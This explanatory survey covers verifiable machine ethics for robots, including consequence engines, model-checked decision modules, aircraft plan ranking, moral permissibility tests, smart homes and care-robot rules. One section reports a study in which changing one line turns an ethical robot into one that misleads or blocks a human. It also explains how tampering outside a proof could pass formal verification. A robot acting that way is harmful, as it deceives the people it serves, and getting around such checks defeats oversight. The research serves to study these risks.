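| Action | Severity for human | Severity for robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |
| Step in early | 4 | 4 |
| Step in at the edge | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

The filter applies first to the severities for the human. The lowest is 4, so it removes "stand still" and keeps the other two actions. Of those, the lowest severity for the robot is also 4, so the filter removes "step in at the edge". Only one action remains, so the robot steps in early. If several had remained, the ordinary controller would have chosen the one that ended nearest its goal.

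If "step in early" is removed from the list, adding up each row favours standing still, with a total of 10 against 18. The filter still selects the edge, because no benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for the human. The e-pucks' numerical score could allow that trade-off unless the designers chose its weights carefully. According to Dennis and colleagues, they had done so.

### What the model checkers found

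Dennis and colleagues first tested the new engine on a copy of the hole experiment. They used AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents that explores every possible execution of a Java program. AJPF needs a finite number of situations, so they modelled the laboratory floor as a grid of 5 by 5 squares with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side, and the robot's goal was beyond the hole. The robot could reach any square in one move. At each step, each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

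AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human without falling in itself. The team then tried a weaker claim, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. This held for both humans.

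That is surprising, because a robot that can reach either of two people may not have time to reach both. Dennis and colleagues explain that this dilemma never arose on their grid. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until the humans had moved. By then it had made its own first move, always to the same far corner, which was the safe square nearest its goal. From that corner, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked the way to human 2. The condition "has a safe path" was therefore false, so the claim was true of human 2 whatever the robot did. If the robot had picked at random among equally good first squares, the result would have been different.

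The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of an event over all possible runs. Human 1 never falls. For human 2, the paper reports a 0.71875 probability of falling, which it attributes to the robot's move to the far corner. That figure is probably the probability that human 2 *never* falls, because the original PRISM output in the open notebook of the Verifiable Autonomy project (2014) shows that the query was for that probability. Human 2 would then fall with probability $1 - 0.71875 = 0.28125$, and the paper's explanation would still apply to this much smaller risk.

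Both humans stay out of the hole in about 72 percent of runs on the grid (28 percent if the published figure is right), compared with 9 percent in the laboratory runs with e-pucks. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot crosses the whole arena in one step. PRISM's probabilities are exact for the grid but are of little use for predicting what the robots do.

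The notebook also describes how the calculation helped with design. An earlier version of the engine scored an action by the worst outcome for any human, so losing one person counted the same as losing two. In that version, human 1 fell with probability 0.125. The team changed the engine to add up the harm, so that saving one of two people scored 10 instead of 20. When they ran PRISM again, the probability that human 1 fell was zero.

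Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine in isolation, so that the result would not depend on the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, $a_1$ to $a_4$. For each action, the test program could return any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. AJPF explored all $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possibilities, 16 combinations for each of the four actions. According to the notebook, one property took almost two hours to check.

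They proved that if the engine selects $a_1$ and predicts that $a_1$ will leave the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that if the engine predicts that the selected action will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that each alternative would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. These results hold wherever someone uses the engine, even if every prediction is wrong, because they cover every prediction a simulator could supply from those four outcomes.

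The proof applies to the Java version. The Python program that drove the e-pucks used the weighted score and was not formally verified.

### An ethical layer on humanoid robots

The e-puck engine could consider every possible move only because its designers had reduced the floor to 30 points, which is impractical for a robot in a house. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst applied the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. That version simulated only a few options but still combined the results into a weighted sum. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the sum with explicit rules in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

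The ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks, such as "go to object B", and the part that turns a task into movements. A simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human. If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner module adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the human's expected path, so the layer can suggest a rescue that the controller never proposed. A decision module picks one task, and a recorder logs the predictions and the reasons for the choice.

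For test rules, the group used Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are familiar, and say plainly that they are not a workable code of ethics. The decision module compares tasks two at a time, in this order:

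1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. If they tie, which gets the robot closer to where a human has told it to go?
3. If they still tie, which keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If that is a tie too, the module prefers a longer wait at the meeting point when the human is far from danger, and a shorter walk when danger is close.

In most of the experiments, two tasks counted as tied on the first question if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger. Without such thresholds, a one-centimetre difference in the human's distance from danger would override a direct order.

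The experiments used two NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a "dangerous" object A and a safe object B. One robot played the human. The other, which walked about twice as fast, had the ethical layer.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Robot's own goal is A; human stands still | Went to B |
| Obedience | Human orders the robot to A | Went to A |
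| Save human | Human walks towards A; robot's goal is B | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Human walks towards A and has ordered the robot there | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Extra rules | As "save human", with the preferences in step 4 switched on and a threshold of 1 metre | Intercepted the human closer to A |

In the "save human" run, the module compared five tasks: going to A, to B or to one of three meeting points. Going to A, to B or to the last meeting point would let the human get too close to the danger. The other two meeting points were equally safe for the human but put the robot in danger, so the module chose the one less dangerous to the robot. The simulator had estimated the walking times incorrectly, so the robot arrived from the side instead of meeting the human head-on. It still succeeded because the layer replanned about once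 a second. With the extra rules, the robot chose a point that allowed more waiting time and got onto the human's path before the human arrived.

Bremner and colleagues report one run of each experiment and describe it as representative of several. The runs show that the layer can apply the laws in the right order but, unlike the 33 e-puck runs, they don't provide a success rate. None included a second human, so the experiments didn't test whether the new layer would dither.

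### Proving that the layer follows its order

To verify the decision module, the group wrote software that translates the module's Python rules into a form AJPF can search. This replaces the hand-made copy that had weakened the 2015 result, although AJPF still examines a model of the Python code rather than the code itself. The test environment supplied every possible answer to the module's queries, such as which of two tasks is safer for the human.

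AJPF proved one property for each law. First, the chosen task never puts the human in significantly more danger than the alternative. Second, if the alternative would have carried out an order better, it would also have put the human in more danger. Third, if the alternative would have been safer for the robot, it would have been worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

With two tasks, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, the group gave up after a week, partly because the environment could return contradictory rankings, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the module selects none. When the group used AJPF to try to prove that the module always selects a task, it quickly found this counterexample.

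Comparisons between real distances cannot be circular, so Bremner and colleagues added the assumption that the answers are consistently ordered. The three proofs then succeeded, each taking 64 to 76 hours and covering about 1.7 million states. The proof that the module always selects a task also succeeded. The group argued informally that the assumption is true and suggested that a runtime monitor could detect violations of such assumptions.

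They argue that three tasks are enough because the planner module adds three. But in the "save human" run, the decision module compared five tasks because the list still included the controller's own two. The comparison probably works the same way for five as for three, but the model checker did not establish that.

The paper describes the result as probably the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote limits this to a simple laboratory scenario. The proof covers the decision module but not the simulation and the planner, which determine what the module has to choose from.

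### Looking one action ahead

Dennis and colleagues noted in 2015 that their engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that an action will lead to a position where every later option is bad. Their own grid illustrates this limitation. The robot's move to the far corner harmed nobody, so the engine did not reject it, but one step later the robot could no longer reach human 2.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, observe that most systems in the field choose the immediately preferred action in this way, and propose planning over sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes. In their test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 40 percent chance of surviving each hour. The next delivery is two hours away, so his chance of surviving until then is $0.4^2 = 16$ percent.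 If he steals, his chance of survival is 75 percent, but Carla has a 25 percent chance of dying. A check that simulated only the first hour would put Hal's chance of surviving the wait at 40 percent instead of 16.

Longer plans would not necessarily stop a robot from dithering, because it can abandon a good plan as easily as a good action. *Mechanical Conscience*, a 2026 paper, instead proposes judging a system's whole path of behaviour by keeping a running total of how far it has departed from what is acceptable. This total could show that a robot keeps turning back, but only after the robot had lost some time.

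### Predictions about people

The layer's predictions about people are also very simple. In the NAO experiments, the simulated human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. A second robot played the human and was programmed to behave this way. A real person might step round the robot, or might know about the danger and be on the way to deal with it.

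Better simulators would help with collisions and falls, but some harms are hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2018 that simulation cannot establish whether an action threatens someone's freedom to decide for themselves, and that it is unlikely to capture privacy within a family or a small group of health workers. A home robot may correctly predict that its owner will fall, yet still be wrong to step in front of them to prevent it.

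### Priorities that never change

The 2015 language also fixes the order of priorities, and every outcome for a human takes priority over every outcome for the robot. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that could avoid its own destruction by moving slightly too close to a person. Most people would accept that, but the language cannot express this exception. It also cannot rate an outcome as worse in one context than in another.

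A proof that the engine follows its priorities does not show that they are the right ones. Dennis and Fisher (2024) make this point about the NAO verification in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, and use a smart home they had programmed to show how easily priorities go wrong. The program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that allows an action to have a bad side effect, but does not allow the bad effect to be the means to the good one. They had given people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In their example, there was a fire at night and people needed the lights to see their way out. The program ruled out the evacuation because the lights counted as a bad effect that served as the means to a good one.

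Each number in that model looks reasonable, and the program applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher doubt that the people affected would have spotted the problem if asked to approve the model. They suggest adding properties about scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as "in a fire, the house always evacuates". A property like this tests the priorities themselves, at least for the situations somebody thinks of.

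### Turning the layer against its user

A robot that can predict how its actions will help a person can also predict how they will cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how much of an ethical layer someone would have to change to exploit this ability. Their experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two floor positions served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One NAO robot played the human and walked to a button without knowing which was right. The other NAO knew, and could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing. It assumed that the human would follow its advice.

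The layer predicted where each action would leave both players, and gave each player $j$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(d_j - 0.25)}}$$

where $d_j$ is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code then determined what the robot tried to maximise:

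| Value maximised | If the human was heading for the right button | If the human was heading for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Human's score | Did nothing | Pointed to the right button |
| Robot's own score | Went to the right button and blocked the human | Went to the right button and left the human to lose |
| Human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button | Did nothing |

The three versions, which Vanderelst and Winfield call ethical, competitive and aggressive, used identical prediction code. The researchers admit that the result is hardly surprising, but warn that a dishonest manufacturer could make such a change, a user could choose bad settings, and a hacker could alter a whole fleet of cars at once. Encryption and authentication would help, but not against someone who stole the keys. The researchers therefore have serious doubts about putting explicit ethical decision-making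 into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

The argument is strongest against ethical layers that can start actions of their own. If someone inverts a check that can only block actions, it will stop harmless ones and let harmful ones through, but the planner still has to propose the harmful ones. An inverted layer with its own planner can search for harmful actions itself. However, many robots need to predict human movement to avoid collisions, so leaving out the ethical layer does not remove every capability an attacker could use.

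Verification can catch some of these changes. If someone reversed the order of preference inside the NAO decision module, the property for the first law would fail. The two-task verification takes less than a minute, so a manufacturer could run it on every software update. It would not detect a change made after the update was installed, so a check also needs the isolation that Schneider asked for.

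A change to code outside the proof could also pass the check. The NAO proof shows only that the module acts on the answer it receives about which task is safer for the human, whatever that answer is. It doesn't cover the code that works out the answer. If someone put the minus sign in that code, the module would receive "safer" for the more dangerous task and select it, and the AJPF check would still pass for all three laws.

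## Choosing among plans when each one breaks a rule

Arkin's governor can always hold fire, but an aircraft whose brakes have failed on the runway has no such neutral option. It can continue into a crewed aircraft, turn right into a member of staff or turn left into the runway lights, and a check that could only block plans would have to block all three. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents an agent for uncrewed aircraft that ranks whole plans by the rules they break and carries out the least bad one, which in this case is to turn left. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier prototype, with emergencies based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

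People assume a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic rules, to save a life. The group wanted to give regulators evidence that an autonomous aircraft would do the same.

### When the ordinary plans run out

A BDI agent makes the aircraft's high-level decisions by choosing from plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and that engineers have verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent therefore reasons about ethics only when no plan fits the situation, or when it has tried the plans that fit and none has worked.

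The agent then asks a separate planner for new plans, sending its goal and a list of ethical concerns for the current phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people". The planner labels each plan it returns with the concerns it might violate. The list depends on the phase because moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The request leaves out how serious each concern is. The group could have included that ranking and asked for the single best plan, but preferred to keep the aircraft's ethical policy private.

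Starting so late saves effort, but ordinary plans never get a label. If the standard turn to the right would take the aircraft low over a crowd, the agent makes the turn without considering the crowd. The design, as Dennis and Fisher described it in 2018, relies on separate testing or verification to guarantee that normal operation is ethical.

### Picking the least bad plan

Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a worse violation. To compare two plans, the agent looks at the worst concern each might violate and prefers the plan whose worst is less serious. If the two are equally bad at the top, it compares what remains. Write $n_k(p)$ for the number of rank-$k$ concerns on the label of plan $p$. The rule then amounts to

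$$p_1 \succ p_2 \iff n_k(p_1) < n_k(p_2)\ \text{ at the highest rank } k \text{ where the two differ}$$

where $p_1 \succ p_2$ means that $p_1$ is the more ethical plan.

In one of the emergencies, an unknown aircraft approaches head on and does not give way. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, so the agent turns right, but its sensor still reports a collision course. All its written plans would only turn it right again, and the agent doesn't use a plan twice for the same goal. It therefore calls the planner, which offers three plans:

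| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule on low flying (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The worst ranks are 2, 4 and 4, so the agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn, which rules out that plan too. The two remaining plans tie at rank 4, but landing also raises a concern of rank 3, so the agent returns to base, and the intruder does not follow.

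Comparing the worst concern first can lead to a different choice from adding up the ranks. In another emergency, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines (ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1), a field with people (5 and 2) or on an empty public road (4 and 2). It chooses the road. If the road were closed, it would choose the field with power lines, because the worst rank there is 4, compared with 5 for the field with people. An agent that added up the ranks would get 10 for the power lines and 7 for the people, so it would land in the field with people.

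As with the consequence engine's fixed priorities, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a graver one. The labels also record only that a plan might violate a concern, not how badly or with what probability. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore outweighs the certain destruction of a power line. Kolker and colleagues, whose insulin case depends on such probabilities, observe that most systems either treat outcomes as certain or maximise expected value. Their own planner uses hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a choice by whether it would still look defensible afterwards, given what the chooser knew at the time.

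### What the agent knows

The main result about the aircraft is that the agent never executes a plan it *knows* to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and that it then executes the least unethical one it has. In symbols, if $P$ is the set of plans available to the agent and $p^{*}$ is the one it chooses, then

$$\forall p \in P:\;\; p^{*} \succeq p$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as ethical as" and compares the violations that the agent believes each plan involves. The abstract of the 2016 paper includes this condition in the phrase "to the best of its beliefs".

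The condition matters because the agent's knowledge about a plan comes from the planner's label. Suppose the planner uses a map that does not show a campsite. It returns "Land in the field" with an empty label, the agent treats the plan as ethical, and the aircraft lands on the campsite. The theorem still holds because the agent did not know about the campsite. It also holds if the planner never proposes a safe airstrip just beyond the hill. The 2013 prototype could not be used to measure how often either failure would happen, because it had no general planner. The researchers wrote the plans and labels for each emergency by hand.

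They then used AJPF, the model checker that later searched the consequence engine, on the emergency with the intruder. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point and each plan could succeed or fail, so AJPF covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. The group checked four properties, one for each concern $\varphi$:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathsf{B}\,\mathit{concern}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathsf{B}\,\mathit{othersViolate}(L_\varphi)\big)$$

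Here $\mathsf{B}$ means "the agent believes", and $L_\varphi$ is a list containing $\varphi$ and the concerns at least as serious. If the chosen plan violates $\varphi$, every untried alternative violates something on that list. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties are weaker than the theorem because they do not test how the agent breaks ties. If a faulty agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn failed, all four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that more properties of this kind can establish that the agent always takes the best option.

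Checking the agent's choice in one emergency also does not verify its choice in others. *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides (Dennis, 2023), lists a more general check that used anonymous plans with no content. The model checker gave the agent plans with every combination of violated concerns and confirmed that it always selected the least unethical one. That result does not depend on what the plans would make the aircraft do, but it does depend on how each plan's violations are labelled.

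### Moral theories as tests on a plan

The aircraft's ranking treats a death as equally bad whether it is a side effect of the plan or a means to the plan's goal. Many moral theories treat these cases differently. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) criticises the aircraft design for leaving out this distinction, and turns several theories into tests that a computer can apply to a finished plan. The tests judge the whole plan because judging each step separately would give wrong answers. For example, a utilitarian who looked at single steps could never accept a small loss now for a large gain later.

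In their notation, a plan $\pi = \langle a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}\rangle$ is a list of actions that takes the world from a starting state $s_0$ to a final state $s_n$ in which the goal is true. Other events, such as the movement of a train, happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. The designer gives each action and fact a number $u$, which is negative if the action or fact is bad. The value of a state, $u(s)$, is the sum of the numbers for all the facts true in it.

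- **Deontological test.** No action in the plan is bad in itself: $u(a_i) \ge 0$ for every $i$. Consequences don't count.
- **Utilitarian test.** No reachable state is better than the one where the plan ends: $u(s_n) \ge u(s')$ for every reachable $s'$.
- **Do-no-harm test.** Every bad fact in $s_n$ would still be there if the agent had skipped any of its actions, in any combination. The plan may end in harm, but must not have caused it.
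- **Double-effect test.** The plan passes the deontological test, at least one of its goals is good, none of its goals is bad, $u(s_n) > 0$, and no bad fact in $s_n$ is a means to a goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the actions would make the plan miss the goal.

The paper applies these to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The plan is a single action, $\langle \mathit{pull} \rangle$, and the goal is that the five survive. Pulling the lever is neutral ($u = 0$). Each survivor counts as $+1$ and each death as $-1$.

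The plan passes the deontological test because pulling a lever is not wrong in itself. It passes the utilitarian test because it ends in a state worth $5 - 1 = 4$, while the only other reachable state, in which the five die and the one lives, is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. It fails the do-no-harm test because the person on the side track would be alive if the bystander had not pulled the lever. It passes the double-effect test because the death is not the means of saving the five. If the death is deleted from the effects and nothing else changes, the trolley still goes down the side track and the five still survive.

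In a variant of the problem, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The final states are again worth 4 and −4, so the utilitarian test gives the same answer. The double-effect test now rejects the plan for two reasons. The designers rated pushing someone as bad in itself, and if the man's death on the track is deleted, he remains on the bridge and the trolley kills the five.

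| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |

### How hard the tests are to compute

The deontological test needs one pass through the plan, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

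The do-no-harm test is much harder because several actions can cause one harm together, and the harm might still occur if any one of them is skipped. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty for means and ends with a plan that switches on an electric light and also lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if either effect is deleted, so the computer has to delete both to detect that lighting the room mattered. Deleting every occurrence can also hide a cause. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, but removing one does. The computer may therefore have to try every combination of deletions, and a plan with 30 actions has about a billion. The test is co-NP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to confirm once the right combination is known, but no known method finds that combination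 quickly in every case.

The utilitarian test has to consider plans nobody has proposed, because one of them might end in a better state. This makes the test PSPACE-complete, as hard as the planning problem. These are worst-case results, and a short plan may be easy to check under any of the theories. But the usual reason for having a separate check is that it is simpler than the planner, and these results show that this isn't always true.

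The tests also depend on how the designer describes the world. Both harm tests check only the final state, so a plan that injures someone and then heals the injury passes. A designer who objects can add a fact, such as "someone was injured", that stays true once it becomes true.

A fifth test in the paper, based on Asimov's first law, forbids the agent from causing harm or allowing avoidable harm. In the trolley problem, it rules out both pulling the lever and doing nothing, so no plan is left. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) builds an ethical principle into the planning problem, so any plan the planner finds will satisfy it. No plan has to be rejected afterward, but the planner still returns nothing if no plan qualifies. A system that must act even then needs a ranking like the aircraft's.

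### Values that change with the situation

The aircraft used a different ranking for each phase of flight, and its designers assumed that it was always in exactly one phase and that they knew all the phases in advance. In a home, several situations can occur at once, such as a fire at night while a parent is wrapping presents. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called Juno that updates its values as the situation changes.

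Each context consists of a logical condition, called a guard, and a set of changes to apply when the guard is true. At the start of every cycle, Juno reads its sensors, resets its values and goals to their defaults, and applies the changes for every context whose guard is true. It passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which returns the permitted actions. Contexts change the information the moral theory works with, such as how much it matters that people can see, but not the theory itself.

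A simple example is an automated home that decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is always worth $+1$, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth $-10$ in the day and evening and $0$ at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off gives $1 - 10 = -9$, so the light stays on. At night it gives $1 + 0 = 1$, so the light goes off. The light also goes off in the day, because daylight keeps visibility good and the $-10$ does not apply.

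The group ran Juno with two moral theories. The utilitarian version chose the action with the highest total. The other followed Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as a means, which the program applies by requiring that anyone affected by a step towards a goal also benefit from the goal. Suppose noisy children are disturbing a parent, and the home can keep them quiet by turning on a games console. The utilitarian version turns it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version turns it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those.

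Kant's rule can only forbid actions, not rank the ones it allows. On a quiet evening, it would permit both evacuating the house and switching on a lamp, so the group used the utilitarian calculation to choose among the allowed actions.

With values that change, a safety rule could hold in one context and fail in another. Dennis and colleagues therefore used AJPF to search every combination and sequence of contexts in the smart home for a violation of

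$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathsf{B}\,\mathit{fire} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{D}\,\mathit{evacuate}\big)$$

where $\mathsf{D}$ means that the agent attempts the action. Both versions passed, so if the agent believes there is a fire, it will at some point try to evacuate the house, whoever is awake and whatever the parent is doing. A resident who later changes the settings could run the check again, and any counterexample would show when the house fails to evacuate. The formula has no deadline, however, and it applies only if the smoke detector works.

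If two contexts can apply at once, Juno requires them to agree on any value that both of them set. This prevents contradictions, but the designer must settle every conflict in advance. The aircraft group had run into the same problem in 2013. If one context ranks harm A below harm B, and an overlapping context ranks A below harm C, the agent cannot compare B with C. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a different approach by Ghosh and Smith, who classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse how it behaves as its surroundings change.

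### Sending plans to outside checkers

All these designs put the rules inside the agent or give them to the people who program it. This is often impractical for legal rules, which differ between countries and need specialists to write them. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from rule checking. Its planner moves personal data around a company's network and sends its plans to a legal checker and an ethical checker, which can run on other servers in other countries.

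The planner sends its lowest-cost plan to the legal checker, which examines every action against the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and rejects the plan if any action is illegal. The planner then submits the plan with the next lowest cost, and continues until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out of plans to submit. The ethical checker picks the best of the legal plans by comparing them on six criteria in order of importance: technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory protection and the amount of data used. A lower criterion matters only if the plans tie on all the higher ones. For example, if two plans are equally safe, one that uses one sensitive category of data beats one that uses two, even if its results are more biased.

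The aircraft's agent could break the Rules of the Air to avoid something worse, but this planner discards every illegal plan before the ethical comparison. That is sensible when the task involves a company's data, because giving up on such a task is usually harmless.

Checks continue while the plan runs. In one scenario, the planner has to process a user's data and deliver the result to a server outside the EU. After it loads five items, the user withdraws permission for one of them to leave the EU. The legal checker rejects the plan, and the planner finds another that uses three items, all with permission. In a harder version, the user then forbids one of those three, and the planner has to start again. Some changes affect only the ethical ranking. When one server's safety level falls from high to low halfway through a task, the ethical checker switches to a route through a safer server.

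Repeating every check after every action is slow. In the simplest version of the system, the checkers requested each fact they needed from the planner, and a task in which nothing changed took 16,916 exchanges between the programs. Hayashi and colleagues cut this to 25 by giving each checker its own copy of the facts its rules depend on and making the planner call the checkers again only when one of those facts changed or a new observation arrived. Across all eight scenarios, computing time fell to 48 percent of its earlier level. The scenario in which the user withdraws permission twice still took about 50 seconds, down from 86, with all the programs on one laptop and no network delays. That delay is acceptable when a company is moving a file, but too long for an aircraft with failed brakes.

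The ethical checker also evaluates only the plans the planner sends, which in the experiments meant at most 16, chosen for low cost. The most ethical legal plan might not be among them. Hayashi and colleagues recognise this and suggest selecting candidates on more than cost or using the checkers to guide the planner's search.

### People choose the ranking

As with the consequence engine, proving that the aircraft follows its ranking does not prove that the ranking is right. The aircraft's designers wrote in 2013 that the agent chooses its actions but that its concerns and policy come from outside. The details of a ranking can be arbitrary. The designers' general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, but their rankings for the brake failure and the fuel emergency treat damage to other property as worse.

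Dennis and Fisher consider it insufficient that the people affected can read and approve an explicit ranking, which is a common defence of such rankings. Their counterexample is a version of Juno, their smart home, that would not evacuate people. Its developers could not agree on how to repair it, which is partly why they left it out of the 2021 paper. They now lean towards describing electricity use as a result of the lights being on, separate from the light that people need to escape. With this change to the description of causes, the electricity use would no longer be a means to the evacuation, and everyone's values would stay the same.

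Dennis and Fisher address this with the kind of scenario test they recommend for the smart home. For the fuel emergency, they used a model checker to try every combination of available landing sites, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. They also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun a set of standard scenarios whenever those values change, and warn someone if the results depart from ordinary ethics.

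Such tests are good at finding mistakes like the one in the smart home, but they can't settle disputed cases, because a test needs a known right answer and people disagree about many versions of the trolley problem. The reply therefore supports the usefulness of verification but doesn't show that any particular ranking is correct, and Dennis and Fisher present it as a first step.

Another response is to leave the hardest choices to a person. Alves, Dennis and Fisher proposed this for driverless cars in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*. They drew on the German government's ethics code, according to which engineers cannot program an ethically unquestionable answer to a genuine dilemma. In their example, the car has a green light and a pedestrian hurries across the road. The pedestrian's safety is worth 10 and obeying the traffic rules is worth 9, so the system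 recommends braking. If another car is close behind, braking endangers the passengers, whose safety is also worth 10. The two options then tie, and the system hands control to the human driver.

The design had not been implemented, and the example makes the handover look unrealistic, since a driver who was not paying attention would have only a second or two to understand the situation and act. The trigger is also fragile, because the system hands over to the driver when two numbers are equal. If a designer had rated the passengers' safety at 9.9, the system would have recommended braking in the same dilemma instead of handing over.

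Somebody also has to decide who has a say in setting the numbers. The ethics statement in the 2021 Juno paper raises the question of whom the designers consult and, more importantly, whom they leave out. The residents of a smart home can change its settings, but the people in a field where an aircraft might land have no such control, and probably nobody has asked them how their safety should rank.

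## Care robots governed by social, legal and ethical rules

SLEEC rules are short conditional instructions that fit a robot's behaviour to social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators and prospective users write them with engineers, which partly answers the question of who gets a say in a machine's values. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published the method for writing them. Research groups in York, Toronto and L'Aquila have since built software that finds mistakes in the rules, checks a robot's design against them, and enforces them while the robot runs.

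In the standard example, a nursing home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule the robot should follow. It should open the curtains unless the resident is undressed. In that case, it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. This rule specifies what to do in each situation, whereas the uncrewed aircraft resolved such conflicts by ranking its concerns with numbers.

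### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of operationalising norms using the example of ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI's developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose its two jobs: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support if it finds the user on the floor or a smoke alarm goes off.

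The group writing the rules first lists what the robot can sense and do. The list separates events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which the robot can look up at any time. A smoke alarm is an event, and whether the user is busy is a measure. The group then collects principles, such as respect for autonomy, from laws, standards, professional codes and the people affected. A robot can't detect autonomy, so the group chooses a concrete proxy for it. For emergency calls after a fall, the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot can recognise from speech. Finally, the group considers how each of the robot's capabilities relates to the proxies and writes the rules.

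This work can change the robot as well as the rules. For example, research on ALMI's norms suggested that the robot should be able to check whether the user is busy and postpone a reminder. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a good outcome if no combination of capabilities and rules is acceptable.

A proxy can fail to capture part of the principle it stands for. For example, someone with a cognitive impairment may refuse help out of confusion, and the robot would record that refusal just as it would a considered one.

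Each rule has the form "when trigger then response, unless condition then other response", and responses can have deadlines. Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mealtime | Inform the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind later |
| R2 | Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
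| R3 | Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

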